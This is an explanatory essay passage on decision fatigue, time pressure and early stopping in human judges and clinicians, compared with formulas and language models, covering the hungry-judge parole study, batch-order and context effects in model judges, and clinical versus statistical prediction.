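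With five minutes left, 46% of the unfavourable cases are short enough to fit, but only 12% of the favourable ones. Unfavourable cases make up 64% of all cases and favourable ones 36%, so the unfavourable cases that fit are 0.64 × 0.46 ≈ 0.29 of the total and the favourable ones 0.36 × 0.12 ≈ 0.04. About 13% of the cases that fit are therefore favourable, compared with 36% of all cases. The longer cases move to the start of the next session, so the favourable share rises again after the break.

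This judge needs to estimate roughly how long the next case will take. She might do that from the thickness of the file, but Danziger and colleagues maintain that the real judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Glöckner therefore ran a version without foresight, which still produced a drop of about 15 points once he left out the last 5% of each session's cases, as in the Israeli graph, and let neighbouring rulings resemble each other slightly. He estimates that time management could explain a drop of 15 to 45 points. Time management does not explain the whole pattern, because his simulated sessions start with about 45% of rulings favourable, and he has no good explanation for why the first prisoner of the day did so well.

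The psychologist Daniël Lakens thinks the drop is too large for fatigue to explain. A fall from 65% to 5% is a difference of about two standard deviations. In Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (2017), he points out that this is roughly the difference in height between young Dutch men and women. If hunger affected people's minds that strongly, he argues, there would be "minor chaos every day at 11:45 a.m.", and nobody would need a study to notice it. This is a good argument against fatigue explaining the whole drop, but it doesn't rule out a small effect alongside those of scheduling and legal representation. Outsiders can't separate these effects because the people who provided the data didn't allow the researchers to share it.

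### How fatigue might change decisions

Danziger and colleagues drew on the theory of *ego depletion*, which says that self-control and difficult choices use up a limited mental resource. However, Glöckner cites a later replication by 23 laboratories, with 2,142 participants, that found an effect of only 0.04 standard deviations. Choudhury and Saravanan (2026), in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, mention other failed replications and say that newer theories emphasise motivation and attention more than a resource that runs out.

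Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, start from a theory of this newer kind. Gathering and weighing information takes effort, and effort becomes more unpleasant as people tire. A tired person should therefore ask fewer questions and rely more on what they already expected. The researchers drew two predictions from this for nurses who answer calls to a Swedish medical advice line and rate how urgently each caller needs care:

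1. A tired nurse will more often give the rating that she usually gives for that type of complaint.
2. A tired nurse will give higher ratings on average, because calling a case urgent is safer than asking the further questions that might rule out something serious.

The study was a *registered report*, which means a journal accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the data. They therefore could not try several analyses and publish the most striking one.

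The researchers mainly compared nurses during the afternoon hours when two shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had been at work for an average of 6.5 hours and had taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had been there for a little over half an hour and had taken about four. Both groups took calls from the same queue in nearly random order, so the tired nurses did not get systematically different patients. The researchers also separately compared busy runs of calls immediately before and after a break.

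Neither prediction held up in either comparison. The researchers calculated *Bayes factors*, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. All four favoured no effect by more than 22 to 1. Someone who had thought both hypotheses equally likely beforehand should now give a fatigue effect a probability of at most about 1 in 23.

These odds probably overstate the case. The researchers' version of the fatigue hypothesis allowed for enormous effects as well as small ones, and a hypothesis with such a wide range scores badly if the true effect is small. In the overlap, the tired nurses rated calls slightly more urgent, by 0.05 standard deviations, and this estimate is nearly two standard errors above zero. The 95% interval, which is more informative than the odds, extends to about 0.10 standard deviations, half the effect the researchers had planned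 to detect. So fatigue may have had a small effect on these nurses, but nothing like the one in the parole study.

The study also did not check whether the ratings were correct. If tired nurses rated some calls too high and others too low, the average would stay the same, and the test of usual ratings would catch only some of these mistakes. Software also guided the nurses through each call, which may have protected them from the effects of fatigue.

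### Why do other studies find an effect?

The nurses' calls also show how easily a researcher could mistake other influences for fatigue. The nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around eight in the morning, 19.3% by six in the evening and 21.1% around midnight. Different people call at night, and ordinary clinics have closed by then, so this rise doesn't show that nurses become more cautious as they tire. When Andersson and colleagues compared tired and fresh nurses at the same time of day, the difference in their ratings almost disappeared.

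Many of the positive findings rest on the weaker kind of comparison. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Doctors prescribed more antibiotics later in a clinic session, and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. Orthopaedic surgeons were a third less likely to schedule an operation for patients they saw late in the workday. Nurses on another medical helpline grew more cautious as their shift went on.

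Gutman and colleagues studied two million visits to Israeli military clinics. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits between 8 and 9 a.m. and in 8.0% between 4 and 5 p.m. Antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections showed no consistent trend, unlike in the earlier research. The researchers attribute the fall in sick leave to fatigue, but they compared visits only by time of day and did not compare tired and fresh doctors at the same hour. The fall may instead have occurred because soldiers who wake up ill go to the clinic early.

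The fatigue explanation is also suspiciously easy to fit to opposite results. Researchers can say that tired doctors give patients what they want if doctors prescribe more antibiotics late in the day, or that they do what the army wants if they grant less sick leave. Andersson and colleagues complain that the direction of an effect is rarely obvious in advance but easy to explain afterwards, so they fixed their two predictions before seeing the data.

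Results outside medicine are mixed. Choudhury and Saravanan reviewed 23 studies. One covered 39,157 American court cases and found small and inconsistent effects on whether judges released people before trial. Another looked at about 600,000 earnings forecasts by financial analysts, whose accuracy fell as they issued more forecasts in a day. That finding is valuable because forecasts, unlike parole rulings, can be checked against actual results. However, the analysts tended to forecast important companies first, so the drop in accuracy may not be due to fatigue alone.

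Lack of sleep might impair judgement more than a few hours of work does, but the evidence on moral and legal decisions is limited. Chatziathanasiou describes a 2017 study in which American judges appeared to give longer prison sentences just after the clocks went forward and people lost an hour's sleep. Holger Spamann, one of the researchers behind the war crimes experiment, showed that the effect disappears if one includes cases in which the judge imposed no prison sentence. Counting only prison terms can make a judge look harsher when she has become more lenient. If she gives one offender two months and another ten, the average is six. If she gives the first offender probation instead, the average prison term rises to ten months. Losing one hour of sleep is also mild, so we can infer little from this study about a doctor who has been awake all night.

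### The hungry judge as an argument for AI

By October 2021, the parole study had more than 1,400 citations on Google Scholar, and it was especially popular with writers on AI and law. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for instance, answered worries about biased algorithms by pointing out that human judges are biased too, and rule less favourably just before lunch. Chatziathanasiou argues that nobody should use the study this way, for two reasons.

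One reason is that it distorts the comparison with algorithms, which bring risks of their own, such as new biases and judges who trust them too much. If people believe that prisoners stay in jail because the judge is hungry, almost any algorithm will look like an improvement. If Israel had handed its early-release decisions to an algorithm because of the study, he says, it would have taken on these risks without solving a real problem. His other reason is that courts depend on public trust, and exaggerated stories damage it. He notes that Germany's far-right party AfD used the study to call for putting judges on a "diet" to make them harsher.

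The argument about trust depends on the other one, since the public ought to know if hunger keeps people in prison. Chatziathanasiou also goes a little too far in concluding that there is no hungry-judge effect, because the known artefacts may leave part of the drop unexplained. But his main point is right. Even if the effect were real, an algorithm would be an odd first remedy, since in the study a meal and a rest brought favourable rulings back to 65%. Advocates of AI in law also have better evidence in the experiments on sympathy and the huge differences between asylum judges, neither of which depends on anyone being tired.

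### Which machines are steady?

A fixed score such as the PSA gives the same result for the same facts at any hour. JEREMY would also give the same result for the same estimates, but a tired person might enter different ones.

A language model doesn't get tired either, but it bases each answer on all the text in its *context window*, which includes the instructions, the question and the earlier conversation. If a court puts a whole day's cases into one conversation, the earlier cases and the model's rulings on them become part of the input for each later case and can influence the result. Starting a new conversation for each case prevents this.

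Companies can save money by giving a model many cases at once, because they pay only once for it to process the instructions. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested how this affects the verdicts. They had five fairly small open models judge 2,000 items each on three tasks: whether a social media comment was harmful, whether a student's short answer was correct, and how many stars a review deserved. The models judged the items in batches of 25, slightly more than the 22 or 23 cases that an Israeli parole judge decided on an average day. Xie and Alanwar then shuffled the items into new batches and had the models judge them again.

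For the comments and the student answers, 11% to 22% of the decisions changed. With four larger models, 6% to 15% changed. One model marked a student's answer correct when given the answer alone, partly correct in two batches, and correct again in a third. Trivial edits to the prompt also changed some decisions, but in the smaller models the share that changed was at least 6.5 percentage points higher with new batches.

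Overall agreement with human labels hardly moved, so a company that checked only its average accuracy would not have noticed. This is noise in the sense that Kahneman and colleagues describe. A simple formula shows why it affects close cases most. If a model calls a particular comment harmful in a share $p$ of all possible batches, two random batches will give it different verdicts with probability

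$$2p(1-p)$$

This is about 2% for a clear case with $p = 0.99$ and 50% for a borderline case with $p = 0.5$. On the star ratings, an easy task, only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed.

A small influence on a model's underlying scores can change many verdicts. In the statistical model that Xie and Alanwar use, with the dividing line at the median, 4.5% of decisions change if the batch accounts for 1% of the variation in scores, and 14.4% change if it accounts for 10%.

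None of this builds up the way fatigue would. When the researchers kept an item in its place and reordered the others, 4.0% of decisions changed for the first item in a batch, compared with between 9.9% and 11.8% for the later positions they checked. The effect comes from what else the model has read and written. Swapping in either the model's verdicts or the texts from another batch changed some decisions.

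Taking a majority vote over nine different orderings of the same batch still left more than half of the changes, because each item had the same neighbours. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time. They did not have people judge the same batches, so their results don't show whether people would be steadier.

Order can matter even within a single case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), language models acted as judges while other models argued for each side. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments substantially changed the outcomes. Some models consistently favoured one position in the order, while others gave unstable answers. A court using a model as a judge could have it decide each case in both orders and send any disagreement to a person.

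Starting a new conversation also doesn't help if the system looks up past decisions and adds them to the prompt. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested this on fictional requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims. In close cases, the model's decision shifted towards the recorded outcomes of similar past requests. For one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the shift was tens of percentage points when the past requests were near-copies of the new one, and much smaller otherwise. Courts often want precedent followed, but a model that follows a wrongly recorded decision will repeat the mistake.

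### Long conversations

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them something else to do, then asked the question again in the same conversation. Some models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model for ten rounds, or were exposed to another model's attempts to persuade them. Others read long texts or did research online, and answered questions about politics before and after. The table gives the share of answers that changed for two of the models.

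| What happened between the two questions | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (moral and safety questions) | 54.7% | 24.9% |
| Persuasion with information (moral and safety questions) | 72.7% | 27.2% |
| Reading (political questions) | 13.5% | 18.4% |
| Online research (political questions) | 1.7% | 10.6% |

GPT-5 changed its answer in more than half of the debates, which is a lot for a system that people might consult on moral questions. But the researchers chose questions on which models often disagree. Changing one's mind after a good argument can also be an improvement, and the study didn't measure whether the answers got better or worse.

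The results also suggest that a conversation's length matters less than its content. Persuasion changed the models' stated answers mostly in the early rounds. Online research also adds a lot of text, yet it changed almost none of GPT-5's answers. But the models' choices of action, such as which tool to use for a task, kept changing as the conversation went on. Geng and colleagues did not test a model deciding hundreds of unrelated cases in one conversation, which would be closer to a judge's long day.

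Even a justified change in a model's answer can be a problem for a court or a hospital, because two people with identical claims may get different decisions if one of them argues with the model for ten rounds. Starting a new conversation for each case and giving each side the same amount of space would reduce this risk, but it would also limit people's chance to correct the model's mistakes about their case.

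### When the model itself changes

Separate conversations do not keep decisions consistent if the supplier replaces the model. A score such as the PSA keeps its weights until somebody revises them, and anyone with the old formula can still calculate the old result. Users of a language model that runs on a supplier's computers may be unable to prevent an update or return to the old version. An update could change decisions on the same day in every court that uses the model, whereas judges tire and retire at different times.

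The differences could be large. In Liu's experiment, one model awarded almost three times as much as another, on average, for the same complaint. Liu compared models from rival companies, and successive versions of one model may well be more alike, so a typical update may change the awards less. An organisation can measure the change by running the same set of old cases through each new version before switching to it. If the verdicts differ, someone has to decide whether the new version has corrected the old one's mistakes or made new ones.

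## What do time pressure and stopping too early do to a moral decision?

Even a well-rested person often has to decide in a hurry. Most research on how time pressure affects moral judgement tests the *dual-process account*, a theory that the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues began to develop in 2001.

Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, explains that Greene's account divides thinking into two types. Type 1 thinking is quick, effortless and unconscious, while Type 2 thinking is slower, effortful and conscious. Greene claims that Type 1 thinking usually leads to *deontological* judgements, which rest on rights and duties, and that Type 2 thinking usually leads to utilitarian ones.

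Two imaginary cases illustrate this. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone hits a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people would divert the trolley but refuse to push. Greene thinks this is because the idea of pushing someone to their death sets off a strong Type 1 reaction, which slower thinking rarely overrides, while the idea of hitting a switch sets off a weak one or none.

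If this is right, people who are hurried or distracted should give fewer utilitarian answers, because they have less chance to override their first reaction. A utilitarian could then argue that a machine has an advantage whenever time is short.

### Do hurried people give different answers?

Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, had 82 people search for digits while judging moral dilemmas. The extra task slowed their utilitarian answers by about 0.75 seconds but did not slow their deontological ones. They gave utilitarian answers just as often with the task as without it. The "interference" in the title was therefore only a delay, which does not prove that anyone was overriding a gut reaction. Jonathan Baron and colleagues later found that utilitarian answers were no slower than deontological ones in dilemmas that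 split people evenly, which suggests that people are just slower to give unusual answers.

In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) had students in Basel read a dilemma and then either answer within eight seconds or think for three minutes before answering. The hurried students gave more deontological answers, but only in the three "high-conflict" dilemmas, in which someone uses violence against one person as a means of saving others. In a second experiment, Suter and Hertwig set no time limits and told students either to answer quickly and intuitively or to take their time. The results were almost the same.

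Another group of students spent the three minutes on a distracting task, and their answers matched those of the students who spent the time thinking. This casts some doubt on the idea that conscious reasoning changes people's answers. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought can also control a first reaction, but the reaction could simply fade.

Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, ran a much larger test, with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Participants had to either answer within 35 seconds or wait 35 seconds before answering. Time pressure made no significant difference across four dilemmas, though it increased utilitarian answers in Footbridge, where Greene's theory predicts the clearest drop.

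| Share of utilitarian answers | Hurried | With more time |
|---|---|---|
| Suter and Hertwig: high-conflict dilemmas | 48% | 69% |
| Suter and Hertwig: impersonal dilemmas | 58% | 65% |
| Tinghög and colleagues: Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Tinghög and colleagues: Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Tinghög and colleagues: throwing someone off a lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Tinghög and colleagues: all four dilemmas | 48.6% | 45.3% |

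Suter and Hertwig's eight-second limit began after the students had finished reading, which took about 27 seconds, whereas the larger study's 35 seconds seem to have included the reading. Some participants in the larger study may therefore have answered before they fully understood the case. If they had guessed, their answers should have moved towards 50%. The Footbridge answers did, but the Switch answers moved away from it.

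Time pressure did not make people noticeably more selfish either. Tinghög and colleagues also gave participants real money to keep or donate to charity. Those under time pressure donated it 44.1% of the time and the others 46.3%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Rehren pooled 68 studies, with 14,003 participants in all, that used time limits, distracting tasks, tiring tasks or instructions to think harder. The average effect was in the direction that Greene's theory predicts, but was only 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.12. Fewer small studies than expected had contrary results, which suggests that some were never published. One standard correction for this moved the estimate to −0.02.

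A small effect remains possible. Studies that confirmed their method changed how people were thinking found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. But many of the 68 studies were small, and very few had registered their plans in advance.

Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, questioned Greene's theory that people reach utilitarian answers by using slow thinking to correct a deontological first reaction. They asked people for an immediate answer, under time pressure and with a pattern of dots to memorise, and then let them think and answer again. Most people who ended up with a utilitarian answer had given it the first time, so they had not needed the correction Greene proposed.

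### Is a different answer a worse one?

If time pressure really did reduce utilitarian answers by a fifth, a utilitarian would call this a loss of quality, while someone who thinks it wrong to push a person off a bridge would call it an improvement. The experiments measure how many people give each answer, so they cannot settle which answer is right.

People's answers to moral dilemmas may not reveal how they reasoned. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that researchers usually label an answer "utilitarian" because it saves more people, then treat the label as evidence of utilitarian reasoning. But someone might choose that answer at random, by mistake, or through reasoning that is neither utilitarian nor deontological. If half the participants pull the lever, the researcher cannot tell whether half of them reasoned as utilitarians or all of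 them guessed. A person might also accept killing one to save more because the killing doesn't upset them much. Patil, Kool and colleagues (2021) raised this possibility, then ran eight studies that linked utilitarian answers to reasoning. But this link doesn't show that giving someone more time will change their answer.

*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. If answers reached through reflection are better, this study favours deontological answers, while Suter and Hertwig's favours utilitarian ones.

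The experiments are also a poor test of how time pressure affects moral decisions outside the laboratory. A doctor in a hurry can overlook an option or miss a crucial fact, but participants in a trolley experiment cannot, because the experimenters tell them exactly what the two options are and what each will cause.

### Stopping before the facts are in

Stopping too early is easier to study in medicine, because a later test often reveals the right diagnosis. Doctors use the term *premature closure* for accepting a diagnosis and no longer considering reasonable alternatives. In 2005 Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon examined 100 cases of diagnostic error in internal medicine and found that premature closure was the most common mistake in the doctors' thinking.

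However, the researchers studied only cases that had gone wrong. Doctors may stop just as early in thousands of other cases and be right. To find out whether stopping early is harmful, researchers would have to compare doctors who stop early with doctors who continue.

Experiments on time pressure in medical diagnosis have produced mixed results. In 2014 Geoffrey Norman and colleagues told some resident doctors to diagnose written cases as quickly as they could and others to be thorough, and both groups got about 45% right. In 2016 Dalal ALQahtani and colleagues used a more stressful form of pressure, telling some residents that they were falling behind schedule. Those residents made 37% more errors than the others. Working quickly may be harmful only when doctors feel they can't slow down for a difficult case.

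Judges also seem to use less information than they have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton on bail decisions, in which a rule with only two factors fitted 75.5% of participants better than the alternatives. The rule was *non-compensatory*, meaning that no amount of other evidence could outweigh the factor that decided the case. Dhami later found the same pattern in records from two British courts. An older study of bail found that judges claimed to consider criminal history, employment and local ties, among other things, but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In trademark cases, American federal courts apply tests with up to thirteen factors but appear to use only two.

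A rule that uses only two facts can fit a judge's rulings well even if the judge considered more. If prosecutors ask for detention mainly when the charge is serious and the record is long, a rule based on the prosecutor's request will predict the rulings of a judge who studies the charge and the record carefully. But if the judge does rely on the prosecutor, the decision is only as thorough as the prosecutor's work. And if the prosecutor in turn relies on what the police decided, nobody may have weighed the whole case.

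### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Crew members reported that the plane was descending towards them, although the ship's combat system had recorded it climbing.

One explanation is *scenario fulfilment*, in which people under stress decide what is happening, then ignore or distort any information that doesn't fit. The roboticist Ronald Arkin used the *Vincennes* as an example in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, his work on building ethical limits into military robots. He described scenario fulfilment as a form of premature closure and argued that robots need not have this problem.

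Arkin has a point, since the correct altitude was already in the ship's computer. Fear cannot make a program overlook a radar reading if it recalculates the probability of an attack with every one. But the program can still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose it starts with odds of 20 to 1 that the aircraft is hostile, because of the gunfight and the mistaken identification. The radar then shows the aircraft climbing, which is, say, five times as likely for an airliner as for an attacking fighter. The odds fall to 4 to 1, which is still an 80% chance of an attack. A crew that started at the same odds and ignored the altitude would have stayed at about 95%.

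The program has used the evidence better than the crew, and whether the airliner survives depends on how certain the program has to be before it fires. Its designers could also have left out the altitude or the possibility that an airliner was there. In that case, they would have stopped too early when deciding what the program should consider, long before the emergency.

### When is it better to stop early?

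The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people usually *satisfice*, meaning they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. This can be the best policy when looking for options takes a lot of time or effort.

Suppose the options that someone might find are spread evenly in value from 0 to 100, and each new one costs $c$ points to find and assess. If the best option so far is worth $r$, the chance that the next one is better is $(100-r)/100$, and it will be better by $(100-r)/2$ on average. Searching stops being worthwhile when the expected improvement equals the cost:

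$$\frac{(100-r)^2}{200} = c$$

If 2 points are deducted for each option examined, $r$ is 80. Someone who takes the first option worth at least 80 will examine five on average and end up with one worth 90, which leaves 80 after the 10-point deduction. Someone who always examines 20 options will find a better one, worth about 95 on average, but will have only 55 left after the 40-point deduction.

A machine can usually examine options with less time and effort than a person. If each option it examines deducts only 0.02 points, $r$ rises to 98, and it should look at 50 on average. A machine therefore has good reason to search longer than a person would, but not forever. In an emergency, the main harm may come from the delay itself, which affects the patient however little computing the search takes.

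The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer applied Simon's idea to ethics in *Moral Satisficing* (2010). He argues that much moral behaviour comes from simple rules, such as doing what one's peers do or accepting the default, and that the results depend on the surroundings. Most people stay registered as organ donors in countries that register them unless they object, while far fewer become donors where they have to sign up. People in both kinds of country may be following the same rule of accepting the default.

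A rule can also have terrible results. In 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his men they could opt out of a massacre of Jews at Józefów, in Poland, and only about a dozen of some 500 did so at first. Gigerenzer suggests that many were following the rule "don't break ranks", which may work well in a fire brigade. A short search is therefore better only when the rule that ends it suits the situation, and a person in a hurry may not notice that the situation has changed.

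### Can a machine consider every option?

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* makes a stronger claim for machines than Arkin does. It says people take shortcuts and stop "before we have considered all of the variables", and that machines do not. It proposes a future medical adviser called HedonMed, which would follow a form of utilitarianism and finish calculating only after considering every relevant factor.

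This is possible for one choice between a few options. But actions lead to further choices, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. If someone has to make 20 choices in a row, with five options each time, the number of possible sequences is

$$5^{20} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{13}$$

A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need about 26 hours to check every sequence of 20 choices with five options each, and about 29,500 years for 30 choices. These figures assume that each action has only one possible result. If each action could turn out in either of two ways, 20 choices would produce $10^{20}$ possible histories, which would take the same computer more than 3,000 years to check.

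A well-designed program doesn't have to check every sequence. If many sequences lead to the same situation, it can work out the best way to continue from there once and reuse the answer. With 1,000 possible situations at each of 20 steps and five options in each situation, it needs only 100,000 calculations. It can also rule out a group of sequences if it can prove that none beats the best one found so far.

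The first of these short cuts may be harder to use on moral problems, because the past can matter. Two situations that look identical may differ morally if someone made a promise in one of them, so the program has to record promises, debts and past injuries as part of each situation. If 60 such yes-or-no facts could matter, there are $2^{60}$ combinations, or about a billion billion.

The philosopher Jakob Stenseke examines such limits in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023). Computational complexity is the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. A problem is *tractable* if this growth is slow enough for a computer to solve large cases in practice. Stenseke cites a 1998 paper by Abdelbar and Hedetniemi on *belief networks*, which represent how uncertain facts depend on each other. They showed that even finding an explanation of the evidence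 that is close to the most probable one is "NP-hard". Roughly, this means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case, and most computer scientists think none exists. A utilitarian machine might face this problem while working out what is happening, before it compares any actions.

Results like this concern the worst cases, and many real problems are much easier. They also apply to human brains, which presumably can't get around them either, so they give no reason to think that people do better. But they are strong evidence against the claim that a machine can always consider everything. A machine that has to act in time must shorten its search, for example by looking only a few steps ahead, ignoring unlikely outcomes or checking a random sample.

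HedonMed would also have to take short cuts. The same paper that says machines take none says HedonMed would switch to rules of thumb whenever it predicted that it couldn't finish in time. It would also satisfice, counting any sufficiently good action as right even if a better one existed. This is a sensible design, and close to what Simon thought people do. Such a machine might still consider far more than a person could in the same time, but its verdict would depend on what its designers had programmed it to skip.

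### Language models that think too little or too long

Some language models, known as *reasoning models*, write out a long chain of working before they answer. In theory, working for longer could keep them from stopping too early, but research in 2025 found that it doesn't always help.

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models working on difficult mathematics and science problems often switched away from a promising approach before making progress with it. More than 70% of their wrong answers contained at least one correct line of thought. Making the models less likely to write words that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively", improved their accuracy without further training. Their wrong answers were generally longer than their right ones, so the models had abandoned correct ideas too early rather than stopped working too early.

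In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues designed tasks on which some models did worse the longer they reasoned. When a trivial counting question included irrelevant numbers, Claude models became more distracted by those numbers as they reasoned longer. When predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to shift their attention from hours of study, which mattered most, to less important details.

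The researchers chose these tasks to expose failures, so the results don't show that longer reasoning is usually harmful, and newer models may avoid the same mistakes. The tasks also had right answers, which moral dilemmas often lack. But a hospital that used a reasoning model to decide which patient to treat first would have to choose how long to let it work. The results suggest testing several time limits instead of assuming that the longest is best, because a distracting detail in a patient's file could do more damage when the model has more time to think.

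### A trial with emergency calls

When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise it quickly so that they can tell the caller to start chest compressions. In Copenhagen, Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues built a program that analysed calls for signs of cardiac arrest. In a 2019 study of recorded calls, it typically detected cardiac arrest after 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers.

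They then ran a randomised trial, published in 2021. When the program detected a possible cardiac arrest, it alerted the dispatcher in about half of the cases, chosen at random. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the real cardiac arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

The program alone still found more of the cardiac arrests than dispatchers working without it, 85.0% against 77.5% over all calls. (The dispatchers' rates in the trial were higher because it included only calls that the program had flagged.) But fewer than one in five of its alerts were correct, compared with more than half of the dispatchers' own suspicions. If the program had sent ambulances by itself, it would have reached some patients whom the dispatchers missed, but it would also have sent many more ambulances to people whose hearts were still beating. Whether that would be an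 improvement depends on how many ambulances there are and who else is waiting for one.

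## Do formulas beat experts when the outcome can be checked?

The Copenhagen researchers could count mistakes because every patient either had a cardiac arrest or did not. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcome, one that could also be checked, such as how well students would do at university or whether prisoners would break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

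In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl distinguish two methods of prediction by how they combine information. In the *clinical* method, a person thinks the facts over, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the *mechanical* method, an equation or other fixed procedure turns the facts into a prediction. Both methods can use the same facts, including recorded human impressions such as an interviewer's rating or a nurse's note that a patient seems confused.

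By the 1990s, 136 studies had compared formulas with experts. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, about as accurate in another 64, and clearly less accurate in eight. Grove and Meehl attributed those eight results to chance and to the experts having information that the formula lacked.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas substantially outperformed them in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis. A later meta-analysis of 67 studies of mental health practitioners found a 13% advantage for formulas in its most rigorous comparisons.

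These advantages are modest, and in about half of the studies the experts did just as well. But the experts rarely did better, despite their training and experience. A tie is often a good reason to use the formula, because applying it to one more case costs almost nothing.

Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. If a man goes to the cinema nearly every week, a formula will predict that he will go this week too, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home. Experts who can overrule a formula may therefore improve on its predictions, but they can also make them worse if they treat too many cases as exceptions.

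### How a crude formula can win

A common way to score a set of predictions is to square each error and take the average, which gives the *mean squared error*. It has two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of how widely they scatter around that average. The equation follows from writing each error as $b + d$, where $b$ is the bias and $d$ is the error minus the bias. The square of each error is then $b^2 + 2bd + d^2$. When these squares are averaged, the middle term disappears because the average of $d$ is zero. This leaves $b^2$ plus the average of $d^2$, which is the square of the noise.

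For example, a doctor predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. Half of her predictions are five days too long and the other half are one day too short. On average she predicts two days too many, and each error is three days away from that average, so she has a bias of 2 and a noise of 3. Her mean squared error is 4 + 9 = 13. A crude formula predicts three days too many for everybody. It has a bias of 3 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 9, which is lower than the doctor's even though the formula is more biased.

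The formula does better than the doctor partly because the errors are squared, so one error of five days counts as much as 25 errors of one day. If a hospital averages the sizes of the errors instead, the doctor and the formula tie at three days each. Squaring makes sense if a large mistake does disproportionate harm, which someone has to judge.

Real formulas leave out facts that matter, so their predictions are too high for some people and too low for others. But two people with the same recorded facts always get the same prediction, so the same kinds of people keep getting wrong predictions.

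In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants who would all come back to court if released, 100 have no fixed address. Inconsistent judges detain 15% of the group at random, and so make 150 mistakes. A formula that treats a missing address as a sign of danger detains those 100 people and releases everyone else. It makes a third fewer mistakes, but it cuts the chance of release for a person with no address from 85% to zero. If such a person is arrested three times, the formula will wrongly detain them all three times, while the judges will do so in only about 0.3% of cases, assuming that each of their decisions is independent.

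Some people will accept this because 50 fewer people go to jail for nothing. Others will think it unfair to concentrate all the mistakes on people who are already badly off. Mean squared error counts errors the same way whoever suffers them, so the formula scores better whether or not its mistakes are fairly distributed.

Consistent errors are also easier to correct. A programmer who learns that people without an address usually come back to court can change one weight and release all 100, whereas no single change would correct inconsistent judges. But the programmer can learn this only if the court sometimes overrides the formula and releases such people.

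### Why a model of the judge can beat the judge

A formula can even beat an expert by imitating that expert. Researchers fit an equation that predicts the expert's judgements from the facts of many cases, without using any information about which judgements turned out to be right. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tried this with clinicians who were using a personality questionnaire to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. The equations, each fitted to one clinician's diagnoses, were more accurate than most of the clinicians.

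This works because the equation captures how much weight the expert usually gives each fact and leaves out the day-to-day variation. A perfect model of the doctor in the earlier example would have her bias of 2 but none of her noise of 3. Its mean squared error would be 4, lower than both the doctor's 13 and the crude formula's 9.

However, some of what looks like noise may be good judgement. If the doctor sometimes adds a few days because a patient has nobody at home to help, and the record doesn't mention this, the model will drop a useful adjustment along with the useless ones.

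The weights in a formula often matter less than one might expect. In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes found that equations giving every fact the same weight often predicted better than experts. *Psychological AI*, an article on building algorithms from psychological principles, describes a method called "select-regress-and-round", which picks a few useful facts, estimates a weight for each, and rounds the weights. Rounding discards information, but it can improve predictions because precise weights estimated from a limited number of past cases partly reflect chance patterns in those cases.

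### Bail in New York

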